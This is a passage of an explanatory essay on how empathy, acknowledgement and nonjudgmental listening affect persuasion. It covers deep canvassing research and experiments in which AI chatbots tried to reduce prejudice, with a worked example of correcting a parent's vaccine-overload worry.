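# Empathy, rapport and nonjudgmental listening in AI disagreement: what they change, and when they become manipulation

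## What it means for an AI to disagree well

People ask AI systems about their health, their politics and their families, and some of what they say when they ask is false. A useful system has to disagree with those claims. It can state the correction and the evidence immediately, or it can first show that it has understood the person, grant whatever is right in their view, ask how they came to hold it, and only then correct them.

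The gentler approach predates chatbots. In deep canvassing, a political campaigner has a long conversation with a voter, listens without judging, and exchanges personal stories related to the issue. In motivational interviewing, a counsellor draws out the client's own reasons for change instead of supplying them. In street epistemology, the questioner asks people in a friendly way how they arrived at a belief and how much they trust that way of reaching it. All three depend on warmth, meaning a friendly, caring manner as distinct from the content of what is said, and aim for rapport, a person's sense of being on good terms with the conversation partner. Researchers have now given language models similar instructions, which makes it possible to study what warmth adds to the effect of the facts alone.

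### One belief, three replies

Suppose a parent tells an AI system that she is delaying her daughter's measles vaccine because "it would overload her immune system". She is wrong about the immunology. The NHS, Britain's public health service, says in *Why vaccination is important and the safest way to protect yourself* that vaccines "do not overload or weaken the immune system" and that children can safely have several at once. One reason is that vaccines contain relatively few antigens, the parts of a virus or bacterium that the immune system recognises and responds to. According to the American Academy of Pediatrics, a young child meets about 2,000 to 6,000 antigens every day, while the entire childhood vaccine schedule contains about 165.

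Antigen counts make it implausible that vaccines overload a child's immune system, but don't rule it out. Studies of children's infections are better evidence, because if vaccines used up a child's defences, children who had more vaccines should catch more other infections. *Vaccine Safety*, a survey of common myths, describes a Danish study of 805,206 children that found no adverse link between the number of vaccinations and hospital admissions for infections the vaccines do not target. An American study of 944 patients compared children admitted with such infections to children who were not, and found no difference in the vaccine antigens they had received.

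Still, the parent's worry has some basis. The Public Health Communications Collaborative's *Communicating about the Childhood Immunization Schedule* acknowledges that children get more vaccines than earlier generations did, although today's vaccines contain fewer antigens than older ones. The NHS warns that people with a weakened immune system cannot have live vaccines, and the measles vaccine is live. But delay also carries a risk, because it gives the child more time to catch measles. According to WHO, the United Nations' health agency, measles itself weakens the immune system and can make the body "forget" protection it had already built up.

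A blunt reply built from these facts might read:

> That is wrong. Vaccines do not overload a healthy child's immune system. The whole childhood schedule contains about 165 antigens, and your daughter meets 2,000 to 6,000 every day. Children get more vaccines than they used to, but today's contain fewer antigens. Measles itself weakens the immune system, and waiting leaves her exposed to it for longer. A child whose immune system is already weak must avoid the measles vaccine.

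One that acknowledges and concedes before it corrects:

> You are trying to protect her, and it is natural to wonder how much a small body can take. Your worry has some basis, since children do get more vaccines than they used to, and a child whose immune system is already weak has to avoid this one. But vaccines do not overload a healthy child's immune system. The whole childhood schedule now contains about 165 antigens, fewer than the old vaccines did, and she meets 2,000 to 6,000 every day. Measles does weaken the immune system, and waiting leaves her open to it for longer.

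And one that opens with questions:

> What have you heard or seen that makes you think vaccines could overload her immune system? Has a doctor ever told you that it's weak? A child with a weak immune system has to avoid this vaccine. Vaccines do not overload a healthy immune system. Children get more vaccines than they used to, but today's vaccines contain fewer antigens. The whole childhood schedule contains about 165, and she meets 2,000 to 6,000 every day. Measles does weaken the immune system, and waiting leaves her vulnerable to it for longer. How do you feel about the delay now?

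(In a live conversation the system would stop after the first two questions and wait. Putting everything in one message keeps the facts equal.)

### The ingredients

The acknowledging reply begins with an acknowledgement, which shows understanding of a view or feeling without agreeing with it. It also makes a concession, which grants that part of the other person's case is right, by crediting the parent with the point that children get more vaccines than they used to. The blunt reply mentions the same fact, but only on the way to rebutting the parent. Neither acknowledgement nor concession is sycophancy, which is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. A reply that called a few months' delay reasonable would be sycophantic, and it would also change the facts given to the parent.

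Asking questions encourages the parent to examine her own reasons and gives the system information it needs. If she answers that her daughter is in the middle of chemotherapy, the right advice on this vaccine reverses. The other two replies, however tactful or accurate, would have left her to work that out herself.

Nonjudgmental listening means drawing out and reflecting a person's view without showing approval or disapproval. In *Listening to Understand*, Itzchakov, Weinstein and colleagues (2024) divide good listening into attention, comprehension and a positive intention towards the speaker, and they stress that positive intention does not require agreement. Human listeners convey much of this with eye contact, nods and tone of voice. A text chatbot has none of these, so it has to rely on accurate paraphrase, relevant follow-up questions and encouraging words.

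None of the three replies contains a story. In deep canvassing, a canvasser might tell the parent about her own child's measles and the parent might respond with a story of her own, which is called narrative exchange. An AI system has no child, so it would have to borrow someone else's story or make one up. The last ingredient is evidence, here the antigen counts and the risks of measles, which is deliberately the same in all three replies. Practitioners usually combine several ingredients in one conversation, so we can't tell from its success which of them mattered.

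### What counts as success

A method can be effective in several senses. The most familiar is belief change, the shift in a person's rated belief or attitude from before to after a conversation. Another is durability, which is whether that shift is still there some weeks later, after the person has been back among the friends from whom they may have picked up the idea. A method can also have relational effects, such as changes in liking, trust, feeling heard, views of opponents and willingness to talk again.

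Another measure is whether the parent ends up better informed, which is easy to confuse with whether her belief changes. Imagine a reply so reassuring that she stops believing in overload but concludes that vaccines have no noticeable effect at all. A few days later her daughter runs a temperature. A better-informed parent would have expected this, since the NHS lists it among the common side effects, but to her it looks like new evidence of overload. Joi (2025), in *Do multiple vaccines overload a child's immune system?*, suggests that temporary fevers and aches like this may be where some families' fear of overload comes from.

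These outcomes don't always occur together because they depend on different things. How much someone likes a conversation partner depends heavily on how the conversation felt, while changing their mind may require a reason they hadn't heard before. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, each with more than 1,800 Americans, in which GPT-4 argued against participants' views on immigration in one and schooling in the other. Attitudes moved by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but participants did not reliably become more willing to see the other side as reasonable and deserving of respect. In earlier work by the same group, political conversations with AI assistance raised respect for opponents even when nobody changed their position on the issue. A blunt reply might therefore change the parent's belief but also make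 her take her next question elsewhere, while a warm one might earn her trust without getting her to book the appointment.

### Reading the numbers

Most of the evidence is a change on a rating scale, which can mislead on its own. People who give a belief an extreme rating once tend to give it a milder one the next time, whatever happened in between. This is called regression to the mean. To account for it, experimenters have some participants hold a control conversation of similar length on an unrelated topic.

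In a hypothetical study, 200 parents start with an average belief in immune overload of 80 on a scale from 0 to 100. Half discuss vaccines with an AI system and end at 68. The other half, the control group, discuss cats and dogs and end at 78. The vaccine group fell by 12 points, but it would probably have fallen by 2 anyway, as the control group did, so the effect is 10 points. To compare this with studies that used other scales, researchers divide it by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's ratings spread around the average. If the standard deviation is 20, the effect size d is 10/20, or 0.5. By convention, a d of about 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Researchers also report results as shares of people. If 15 of the 100 parents in the vaccine group end below the midpoint of the scale, and 3 of the 100 in the control group do, the effect is 12 percentage points.

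The same result can look large or small depending on which figure is reported. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had AI models argue with Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. In their second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 points in a control group that talked about pets, firefighters or the medical system. That gives a d of 0.88, a large effect. Yet average belief after the conversation was still 65.9, well on the "true" side of the scale. Of those who had started above the midpoint, 23.1% ended below it, compared with 1.5% in the control group. The d was large partly because the experiment admitted only people who rated their theory at 50 or higher, which narrowed the spread of ratings to about 15 points. With a spread of 30, the same fall would have given a d of about 0.44. Participants gave their second rating right after the chat,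 so these figures don't show whether the change lasted.

Comparing a conversation about vaccines with a control conversation on an unrelated topic, such as cats, can show that the vaccine conversation had an effect, but not that warmth caused it. To test warmth, experimenters have to compare warm replies with blunt ones or run an ablation, which removes one ingredient from a treatment to see whether the effect survives. These comparisons need many more participants, because two versions of a working treatment differ less from each other than either does from the control. Costello and colleagues calculate that the comparisons between versions in their first experiment could reliably detect only gaps of at least about 6 to 7 points, more than half of the full effect. If a study of that size finds no difference, it rules out warmth as the main cause, but warmth could still add a few points.

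### Why warmth might help

Costello and colleagues offer several competing explanations of how AI conversations change minds, two of which bear directly on warmth. One is content-based: people revise a belief when they meet relevant counterevidence that answers their own reasons. If this were the whole explanation, the three replies to the parent should work about equally well. The other is interaction-based: some of the effect comes from the conversation being personal, nonjudgmental and non-confrontational, so the blunt reply should work less well.

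In *Listen for a change?*, Santoro, Broockman and colleagues (2025) name three ways listening could aid persuasion: it may reduce defensiveness, prompt more thought, and improve how people see the persuader. The defensiveness argument is that a correction can threaten someone's self-image. A parent who is told she is wrong about vaccines may hear a judgment of her as a mother, and feel she has to defend herself before she can consider the facts about antigens. The psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky, quoted by Medical Xpress (2024), argues that affirming people's deeply held attitudes makes them "sufficiently comfortable to process corrective information". Itzchakov and colleagues tested a similar explanation in four experiments, one with a video and three with live conversations. When someone who disagreed with them listened well, speakers felt more connected to that person, examined their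 own attitudes less defensively, and ended up with less extreme views.

That result is encouraging, but the outcome was more moderate views, which are only sometimes an improvement. The listeners were not trying to correct anyone. A parent who goes from being certain about overload to thinking it half likely is less extreme but still mistaken, and the same process could presumably weaken a correct belief.

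The argument that listening changes minds by making people think draws on the elaboration likelihood model, a standard theory of persuasion. In Argyle and colleagues' summary, people who weigh an argument carefully should change their minds more substantially and durably than people who rely on surface cues. Itzchakov and colleagues attribute listening's effect to this careful thinking because, in earlier studies, speakers' attitudes changed even though the listener had expressed no view for them to copy out of liking. But careful thinking helps only an argument that holds up, and Argyle and colleagues note that closer scrutiny sometimes increases resistance.

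Liking is the most awkward of the three routes because warmth makes a claim more persuasive whether or not it is true. A parent who accepts a correction because the system seems kind would accept an error for the same reason. This matters later for distinguishing tact from manipulation.

### Why it might not

A person has to state her case to be heard out, and stating it can make her more convinced of it. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied international debating competitions, where the organisers assign sides at random. Debaters became more confident in the side they were assigned and shifted their factual beliefs towards it, and hearing the opposing arguments for an hour did not undo this. The parent, when asked what makes her think of overload, may likewise come up with a better argument for it than she had before.

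The comparison is imperfect, since debaters are trying to win and a person talking to a good listener has less reason to. Research on listening is mixed on this point. Itzchakov, Kluger and Castro (2017), in *I Am Aware of My Inconsistencies but Can Tolerate Them*, proposed that a nonjudgmental listener lets speakers notice contradictions in their own attitudes, which is the opposite of rehearsal. But DeMarree (2023), reviewing this research, concludes that good listening leaves people's views clearer as well as less extreme. *The Listener Sets the Tone* (2018) distinguishes clarity, which is knowing what one thinks, from correctness, which is confidence that one's view is the right one. It predicts that listening raises only clarity, and with it the intention to express the view. If so, the parent would grow no surer that she is right about overload, though she might be readier to tell other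 parents about it. Much probably depends on whether the listener's question leads her to defend the belief ("Why do you believe that?") or to test it ("What would you expect to see if it were true?").

A different risk of acknowledgement is that people take it for agreement. In experiments by Itzchakov and colleagues, speakers who were listened to well rated their listener's attitude as closer to their own, although the two disagreed. The researchers count this as a sign of depolarisation, and it may be one, but it could also mean that some speakers mistook attention for agreement. The parent who reads that "it is natural to wonder how much a small body can take" may wrongly remember, a week later, that the AI agreed with her about waiting.

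## Deep canvassing, and the experiment that isolated listening

Deep canvassing began after 52% of California's voters approved a ban on gay marriage in 2008. Dave Fleischer of the Los Angeles LGBT Center went with his canvassers to the neighbourhoods where his side had lost most heavily and asked people why they had voted for the ban. According to The Assembly, a North Carolina news outlet, the canvassers found over thousands of conversations that people were willing to talk, but that none of their ideas about how to persuade voters worked. Eventually, telling a personal story and asking the voter for one seemed to help.

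### A conversation at the door

The Assembly followed canvasser Melanie Mitchell as she campaigned on abortion before North Carolina's 2024 election for governor. On one doorstep she met Steven Demastus, who called himself "a Trump guy" and usually voted a straight Republican ticket. Their conversation covered most of the standard steps in about ten minutes.

A deep canvasser first asks where the voter stands, often on a scale from 0 to 10, and why. Demastus answered that he had teenage daughters and was entirely against the government telling women what to do. A conventional canvasser might have recorded him as a supporter and moved on, but Mitchell had been trained not to take such answers at face value. The New York Times' *How Do You Change Voters' Minds* (2016) describes a training session at which Fleischer's organisation warned volunteers about "fake 10s", people who consider themselves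 opposed to discrimination but can still be swayed by an appeal to fear.

The canvasser then listens without judging and asks open questions that lead from opinions to experiences. Mitchell asked whether anyone Demastus knew had ever needed an abortion. He said no, but went on to say that he had become a father at 16 and again a year later, that both children had disabilities, and that he had stayed at home to raise what became a family of four. Canvassers don't always manage to withhold approval, and Mitchell agreed with a neighbour who said abortion was a private matter.

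In the next step, the narrative exchange, Mitchell told Demastus that when she was pregnant at 19, she was so ill that doctors said it was her or the baby, and she chose an abortion. He replied that he wanted his daughters to be able to make that decision for themselves.

The canvasser makes her case only after this, and she ties it to what the voter has said. Mitchell described the two candidates' positions on abortion, pointed out that Demastus seemed to care about the choices his daughters would have, and asked him to think about that when he voted. "I'll consider your guy," he said. Canvassers commonly finish by asking for the rating again, which prompts the voter to notice any change and explain it. That second rating is nearly worthless as evidence, because a polite person who has just heard about a stranger's abortion may raise their rating by a point to please her. Researchers therefore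 measure attitudes in separate surveys, days or months later.

### From a faked study to a real one

The first scientific paper on the method was a fraud. In 2014 Michael LaCour and Donald Green reported in *Science* that a single conversation with a canvasser had changed attitudes to gay marriage for months. The Monkey Cage's *How do you soften attitudes about transgender people* (2016) recounts that LaCour could not explain suspicious patterns in his data, and that Green then retracted the paper. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, two political scientists who had helped to expose the fraud, then ran a genuine test and published it in 2016.

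They worked in Miami, where the subject was transgender people. According to The Assembly, they sent a baseline survey to 68,000 voters and randomly assigned 1,825 of them to a visit about either transgender issues or recycling. Most people don't answer the door, and those who do may be friendlier or less busy, so the recycling visits let the researchers make a fair comparison between people who had answered in each group. The canvassers spoke with 501 voters, and the researchers sent follow-up surveys three days, three weeks and three months later.

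Roughly one person in ten changed their attitude towards transgender people. The effect was about 0.2 standard deviations, which is small by convention but unusually large for politics, and it lasted at least three months. Broockman said in a radio interview that it was basically the largest effect he had seen from any political tactic.

The cause was unclear. The canvassers told stories about transgender people and asked voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different. Broockman and Kalla thought the second step, which they called analogic perspective-taking, was the key. The term means understanding someone's experience through a parallel one of your own. But the conversations also involved nonjudgmental listening, other stories, and basic information about who transgender people are, and the experiment had not varied any of these separately.

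### Arguments with and without stories

*Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2020) began to test the components of deep canvassing separately. In three field experiments, 230 canvassers talked with 6,869 voters in seven parts of the United States. The experiments measured "exclusionary attitudes", meaning prejudice against a group and opposition to policies that would help it.

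The first experiment concerned unauthorized immigrants. Kalla and Broockman had canvassers first ask voters for their view of a policy and the considerations they saw on each side. Some canvassers then relied on arguments alone. Others had the same conversation but also exchanged stories with voters and listened without judging. Arguments alone had no detectable effect on prejudice or policy views. The fuller conversation reduced exclusionary attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations, and the reduction lasted at least four months.

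That is a very small effect. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.08 moves about 3 in 100 people across the midpoint. Campaigns are still interested because elections can be close and, as Kalla and Broockman point out, most other methods known to reduce prejudice wear off within days or take months of intensive work. The Assembly describes a later experiment in which canvassers phoned 695 voters before the 2020 presidential election and gained 3.1 new supporters for Joe Biden per 100 completed calls.

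The other two experiments returned to transphobia. Conversations at the door again had an effect of 0.08, and phone conversations had an effect of 0.04.

The immigration experiment shows that something in the narrative exchange mattered, but it can't show whether that was the listening or the stories, because it compared a conversation that had both with one that had neither. The listening alone might have produced the effect, or the canvasser's story alone, or the voter's. It's also possible that the stories worked only because listening had first put the voter at ease, in which case dropping either would eliminate the effect. Kalla and Broockman say that their experiments cannot isolate a mechanism.

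The researchers had theoretical reasons to expect both stories and listening to help. People recognise an argument as an attempt to persuade them, while a story feels more like entertainment and is harder to rebut. A voter who hears that immigrants are only a small share of the population can answer that they will still compete for jobs, but she has no such obvious reply to an account of one immigrant's life. Being listened to should make her less defensive. She may even state the opposing case herself, which threatens her self-image less than hearing it from someone else.

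### Whose story matters

Fleischer's team had an early clue that seemed to favour listening. Six to nine months after the conversations, the canvassers called voters back and asked what they remembered. The voters remembered that the canvassers had been nice and what they themselves had said, but they had forgotten the canvasser's story.

Later research suggested otherwise. "The most important story is the canvassers'," Kalla told The Assembly. The two observations are compatible because people can keep a changed attitude after forgetting what changed it. So what voters remember fondly is poor evidence of what persuaded them.

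The 2020 experiments had already hinted at this. In one version of the door-to-door conversations about transphobia, canvassers showed voters a video of someone else telling a story instead of telling their own, and prejudice still fell. Kalla and Broockman concluded that voters don't need to recall a parallel experience of their own. Hearing about someone else's life can be enough, even when the canvasser isn't the one telling the story. That would help an AI system, which could pass on a real person's story.

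It also seems to matter little who the canvasser is. Kalla and Broockman found no significant difference between canvassers who belonged to the group under discussion and those who did not. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion from eight experiments in *Shared Demographic Characteristics Do Not Reliably Facilitate Persuasion in Interpersonal Conversations*. Campaigners had formed the same impression. *Deep Canvass Deep Change* (2019), a practitioners' report on conversations about immigration, lists undocumented people, their relatives and allies among the effective messengers. Having something in common is a familiar way to build rapport, so if it adds this little to persuasion, rapport itself may add less than canvassers believe.

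The method had mixed results in Maine in 2018, when canvassers for Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health organisation, listened for each voter's moral values and framed their message about abortion to match. If a voter mentioned fairness, the canvasser talked about treating women fairly. According to The Assembly, voters became more willing to take actions such as writing to Congress, but the evidence was inconclusive on whether the canvassing changed their policy views or reduced stigma.

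### Separating listening from the story

A 2025 experiment by Santoro, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues finally separated the two ingredients. They recruited 1,485 Americans to discuss unauthorized immigration with professional canvassers in video conversations of about ten minutes. The canvassers followed the researchers' instructions.

Two independent random draws decided what each canvasser did. One settled whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant. The other settled whether the canvasser practised high-quality listening, which The Varsity's *Can listening make you more persuasive* (2025) describes as asking open-ended questions, avoiding judgment and showing engagement. This produced four kinds of conversation:

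| | Without high-quality listening | With high-quality listening |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the story** | neither ingredient | listening only |
| **With the story** | story only | both |

The 2020 immigration experiment had tested only two of these combinations, both story and listening together and neither one. With all four, researchers can test whether the story works better when the canvasser also listens well. Suppose the story raises support for a policy by 5 points when the canvasser does not listen well. If listening opens people up to persuasion, the story should raise support by more than 5 points when the canvasser listens well.

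Santoro and colleagues found that the story was just as effective without high-quality listening. It reduced prejudice and changed policy attitudes, and the change was still there five weeks later. They had registered their plan in advance, so they could not have searched afterwards for an outcome on which listening failed. Three of the four authors had worked on deep canvassing or related conversations, and they describe the result as surprising.

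Listening well did not make the canvassers more persuasive, even though it had the three effects that were supposed to aid persuasion. Participants thought better of canvassers who listened well, and they processed the conversation more. The Varsity, a student newspaper, reports that they were also less defensive. These results make it unlikely that the canvassers listened badly and participants noticed no difference.

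One possible reason is that the routes don't lead to belief change as reliably as the theory assumes. A participant can like a canvasser and still think he is wrong about immigration, and thinking harder can produce objections to his argument as well as doubts about one's own. Listening may also have moved participants in opposite directions, which could average out to no effect. Given an attentive audience, some may have talked themselves further into their view, as the debaters in Schwardmann and colleagues' study did, while others reconsidered.

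The sample size gives a rough idea of how large a benefit the experiment could have missed. If the four groups were equal, each had about 371 people, and the difference between "both" and "story only" has a 95% margin of error of about 0.14 standard deviations. The margin is about 0.20 for whether listening makes the story more effective, because answering that means comparing two uncertain differences. Researchers can narrow these margins by adjusting for participants' earlier attitudes. If those explain three quarters of the variation in later attitudes, the margins fall by half, to 0.07 and 0.10. The margins widen again when participants skip the five-week survey.

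So an estimate near zero rules out listening having even the size of effect that researchers usually call small. It doesn't rule out a gain of 0.05, and the whole effect of deep canvassing on immigration attitudes at the door was only 0.08. The experiment is good evidence that a story can persuade without high-quality listening, but weaker evidence that listening adds nothing.

The experiment was also not designed to test the effect of contempt. Kalla and Broockman's example of what provokes resistance is Hillary Clinton's description of many Trump supporters as a "basket of deplorables", which is much harsher than skipping the open-ended questions. A conversation partner who insults people might do worse than one who merely fails to draw them out.

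The participants had also agreed to a conversation before it began, whereas canvassers have to persuade people at the door to talk. Down Home North Carolina, the group that employed Mitchell, had knocked on 114,000 doors by the end of August 2024 and had about 14,500 conversations, roughly one for every eight doors. Mitchell said that one man had tried to run her over and that others had called the police. If listening keeps a wary voter talking long enough to hear the story, it contributes to persuasion in a way that an experiment with recruited participants would not measure. The same could be true of a chatbot, whose users can close the window at any time.

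### Why listening can still make people less extreme

In experiments by Itzchakov and colleagues, people ended up with less extreme attitudes after someone who disagreed with them listened to them well. This finding and the null result appear to conflict, but both can be right because the experiments used listening differently and measured different things.

Itzchakov and colleagues compared poor, moderate and high-quality listening. They were concerned that people in a disagreement spend the other person's turn preparing a rebuttal, which can push the speaker further the other way. A good listener holds the rebuttal back. *Why listening well can make disagreements less damaging*, a listening researcher's summary of such work in Psyche, gives an example. The listener asks someone how they think their candidate's economic plans will affect the country, instead of telling them the plans will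 damage it. Nobody has supplied a counterargument, so if the speaker's view shifts, it is probably because of something she noticed while explaining it. Santoro and colleagues' experiment instead tested what listening adds to a story that already gives people a reason to reconsider. The doubts that listening brings out there may be ones the story would have raised anyway.

The choice of measure matters just as much. Suppose two voters rate their support for a policy at 10 and 90 on a scale from 0 to 100. After talking to a good listener, each sees some weaknesses in her own position and moves 10 points towards the middle, to 20 and 80. Both have become less extreme, but average support is still 50. This would be a success in an experiment on depolarisation, but it would register as no effect in an experiment on persuasion, which measures whether people moved towards the policy. The movements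 cancel completely only when the two sides are balanced. In a group that mostly opposed the policy, the same moderation would appear as a modest gain in average support.

The evidence that listening alone moderates attitudes is mixed. In recent experiments on political disagreement, some with imagined conversations and some with a video of a listener, good listening consistently made people more open to political opponents but did not change their political attitudes. Moin (2025), in *Deep Listening Training to Bridge Divides*, found attitude change after training people with opposing views to listen to each other. That study took place in a real cross-national setting, but its design was "semi-causal", so we can't tell how much of the change came from the listening.

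The inconsistency may come partly from how well people listen in the conversations that researchers use for comparison. A bad listener may harden people's views, which would make a good listener look more effective than she would beside an ordinary one. By contrast, *The effects of listening on speaker and listener* studied conversations about people's strengths of character, a topic pleasant enough that people listened well even without training, and the training made little difference.

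## Chatbots that deep-canvass

To deep-canvass a city, a campaign has to train people to listen to strangers, then send them to knock on doors, most of which go unanswered. A language model could hold thousands of these conversations at once for little more than the cost of computing. But it lacks the personal experiences that canvassers share with voters. Three research teams have nevertheless tested chatbots modelled on deep canvassing, one on attitudes to undocumented immigrants and two on attitudes to transgender people.

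### An AI canvasser on immigration

In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues randomly assigned 1,108 American adults to one of two conversations with an AI. Three of the four authors had also run the conspiracy experiments in *Just the Facts*, where the AI argued from evidence. This time they prompted a language model to hold a long, emotionally resonant conversation that encouraged people to take an immigrant's perspective. It asked participants about their own experience of immigration, told them stories about immigrants, and gave them information.

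The control group discussed smartphone preferences in a conversation with a matching structure. Any difference between the groups must therefore come from something specific to the immigration conversation, but that could be the subject, the stories or the facts.

Right after the conversation, prejudice was lower in the immigration group (d = −0.12) and support for pro-immigration policies was higher (d = 0.14). If attitudes follow a bell curve, shifts of this size move about 5 in 100 people across the midpoint. Five weeks later, during the 2024 election, prejudice was still 2.56 points lower on a scale from 0 to 100. The reported p-value of .005 implies a margin of error of roughly ±1.8 points, so the lasting effect could be anywhere from under 1 point to over 4.

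It's less clear how much of the initial effect lasted. An earlier version of the paper, *Deep canvassing using AI*, reported that 30 to 40% of it remained, which for prejudice would be about 0.04 or 0.05 standard deviations. The newer figure of 2.56 points looks larger, since it would be about 0.10 standard deviations if ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points. The two versions presumably adjust or measure the outcome differently.

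### Which exchanges went with change

Costello and colleagues used a language model to help label what happened in the transcripts, then looked for the kinds of exchange that predicted attitude change. The strongest predictor, for both prejudice and policy views, was a three-step sequence in which the AI asked about the participant's experience with immigration, the participant acknowledged having none, and the AI told a concrete story about an immigrant. Purely informational exchanges did not predict change.

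In an imagined example of the sequence, the AI asks a man whether he has ever known an undocumented immigrant. He says he hasn't, and the AI tells him about a roofer who has paid taxes for fifteen years and could not go home for his father's funeral. In an informational exchange, the man would ask whether undocumented immigrants pay taxes, and the AI would answer with figures.

The sequence worked best when the participant had nothing to contribute, which is a little surprising because deep canvassers usually hope that voters will find a parallel in their own lives. Perhaps a person who has just said he knows no immigrants has noticed how little his opinion is based on personal experience, and has no story of his own to set against the one he hears.

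But the finding is correlational, because the researchers did not randomly assign participants to the sequence, and participants helped determine whether they went through it. Someone with no experience of immigration may hold a weaker opinion that almost any conversation could have shifted. Someone who dislikes the AI's purpose may ignore its personal questions and demand statistics, which would make informational exchanges a sign of resistance rather than a cause of failure. To find out whether the stories make a difference, researchers would have to compare the chatbot with a version that leaves them out.

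In randomised experiments with human canvassers, a story about an immigrant changed attitudes, while arguments alone had no detectable effect. This makes the causal reading more plausible. So there is good reason to think that stories help, but weaker reason to think that the question and the "no" before them do.

Story and information are also hard to separate. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), bots talked to Americans as members of the opposing political side. The researchers had a language model score all 4,012 conversations from 1 to 5. The partisan bots averaged 2.83 for contradicting stereotypes of the other side, compared with 1.33 for control bots that talked about cats and dogs. The two groups differed less consistently in empathy and friendliness. This doesn't prove that contradicting stereotypes caused the drop in animosity, since a bot that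 talks about cats has little occasion to contradict a political stereotype. Still, the roofer's story would score well on the same measure because it contains facts about a man who pays taxes. Those facts may explain part of the effect attributed to narrative in the transcript analysis.

### Two chatbots on transgender rights

*Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents* (Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler chatbot built to reduce prejudice against transgender people. The chatbot detected the topic of a participant's message and replied with a relevant passage the researchers had prepared in advance. Some passages gave information, and others described the experiences of third parties. The researchers based the scripts on those that transgender allies had used in the original door-to-door study.

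Offer-Westort's team collected more than 5,000 survey responses through Facebook Messenger in spring 2023, according to the University of Chicago research page *Response Adaptive Experiments*. Attitudes moved relative to a control condition, even when participants knew they were talking to a chatbot. The estimated effects were positive and statistically significant after adjustment. But people dropped out at different rates in the two groups, and under worst-case assumptions about this dropout, Offer-Westort and colleagues could not rule out an effect of zero.

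The third experiment had the same problem. In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026), Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues randomised 2,877 Americans in November 2024. Of these, 1,430 talked with GPT-4o about transgender rights for about six exchanges, and 1,447 went straight to the final questions with no conversation.

The researchers combined deep canvassing with moral matching, which means fitting an argument to the listener's values. Participants first completed a questionnaire on five "moral foundations": care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The model received their answers and was told to act as an expert persuader. It was to make contact, draw out and validate the participant's values, then build understanding through shared values or personal stories. It was to do all this before making a case for transgender rights in the participant's moral terms and suggesting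 an action. For someone who valued fairness, the case might be about equal treatment at work, while someone who valued authority might hear about the positions of medical associations. If the participant disagreed, the model was to look for common ground instead of arguing.

Immediately afterwards, participants who had talked with GPT-4o rated their feelings towards transgender people 3.9 to 5.2 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100, depending on the statistical adjustment. Support for transgender rights rose by 0.09 to 0.13 standard deviations. Willingness to sign a petition, share messages or raise the subject with friends and family rose more, by 0.23 to 0.28 standard deviations.

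However, 12.2% of the conversation group had dropped out by then, compared with 1.5% of the control group. If the people who left were the most hostile, the average among those who stayed would look friendlier even if nobody had changed their mind. To simulate the worst case, Crabtree and colleagues in effect removed the roughly 11% of control participants with the least favourable answers and compared the groups again. The effect on willingness to act remained, at 0.07, but the estimates for feelings and attitudes fell below zero. That scenario is extreme, and all the results held under milder corrections.

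After a week, only 1,155 participants answered again. In the most heavily adjusted analysis, the effect on feelings had fallen from 3.9 points to 1.7, and the effect on willingness to act from 0.23 to 0.04. Neither remaining effect could be distinguished from zero. The estimated effect on attitudes was almost unchanged at 0.09, but with so many people gone, it was too uncertain to count as evidence of a lasting effect. Crabtree and colleagues describe the gains as fading, which is fair for feelings and willingness to act but may be wrong for attitudes.

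The evidence for moral matching is weaker than the evidence for the conversation as a whole. GPT-4o appealed to fairness more than any other value in about nine out of ten chats, whatever the participant valued. It appealed to both of a participant's top two values in 36% of chats and to neither in 16%. Immediately afterwards, a full match was associated with feelings about 4.8 points warmer than no match, but there was no detectable difference a week later. Because the model defaulted to fairness and care, the participants it matched were mostly people who already cared about those values, and they may have been easier to persuade. The researchers adjusted for this, but adjustment can't rule out such differences as well as random assignment can. In randomised experiments, Argyle and colleagues found that customised AI messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

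### The sizes beside those of human canvassers

The effects, in standard deviations, look similar to those of people at the door:

| Subject | Who talked | Effect | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | Human canvassers (Kalla and Broockman) | 0.08 | at least 4 months |
| Immigration | AI (Costello and colleagues) | 0.12 on prejudice, 0.14 on policy views | prejudice still lower after 5 weeks |
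| Transgender people | Human canvassers in Miami | about 0.2 | at least 3 months |
| Transgender rights | AI (Crabtree and colleagues) | 0.09 to 0.13 on attitudes | uncertain after 1 week |

The first two rows don't establish that AI canvasses better than people on immigration, because the AI effects were measured minutes after the chat, when the story was fresh, and the human effects in surveys days or months later. The fairest comparison with 0.08 is the AI effect at five weeks, which could be a little smaller or about the same, depending on the version of the paper. The outcomes also combine different questions, and the AI experiments recruited people willing to take a survey online.

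In *Durably reducing transphobia*, Broockman and Kalla report that voters who spoke with human canvassers in Miami also became more supportive of a law against discrimination, and remained so after the researchers exposed them to counterarguments. Measuring an attitude as soon as a chat ends doesn't show whether it would withstand counterarguments.

AI is clearly cheaper. Crabtree and colleagues paid about $0.15 per conversation, so a campaign might accept a weaker effect to reach many more people. Some campaigns already use AI this way. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* quotes Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, a Democratic firm working in the 2026 midterm elections, as saying it has "trained an AI to deep canvass". The firm has sent over 3 million text messages and had over 35,000 conversations, roughly one for every 86 texts, while Down Home North Carolina's canvassers had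 one for every eight doors. The few people who answer a campaign's text may be unusually interested in politics or unusually lonely, and none of the experiments show how persuadable they are.

### What story can an AI truthfully tell?

A canvasser who tells a voter about her own abortion offers evidence from her own life and takes a risk by sharing it. An AI can't do either, but it can tell a story about somebody else, as human canvassers have done successfully, so it has no obvious need to invent a personal history.

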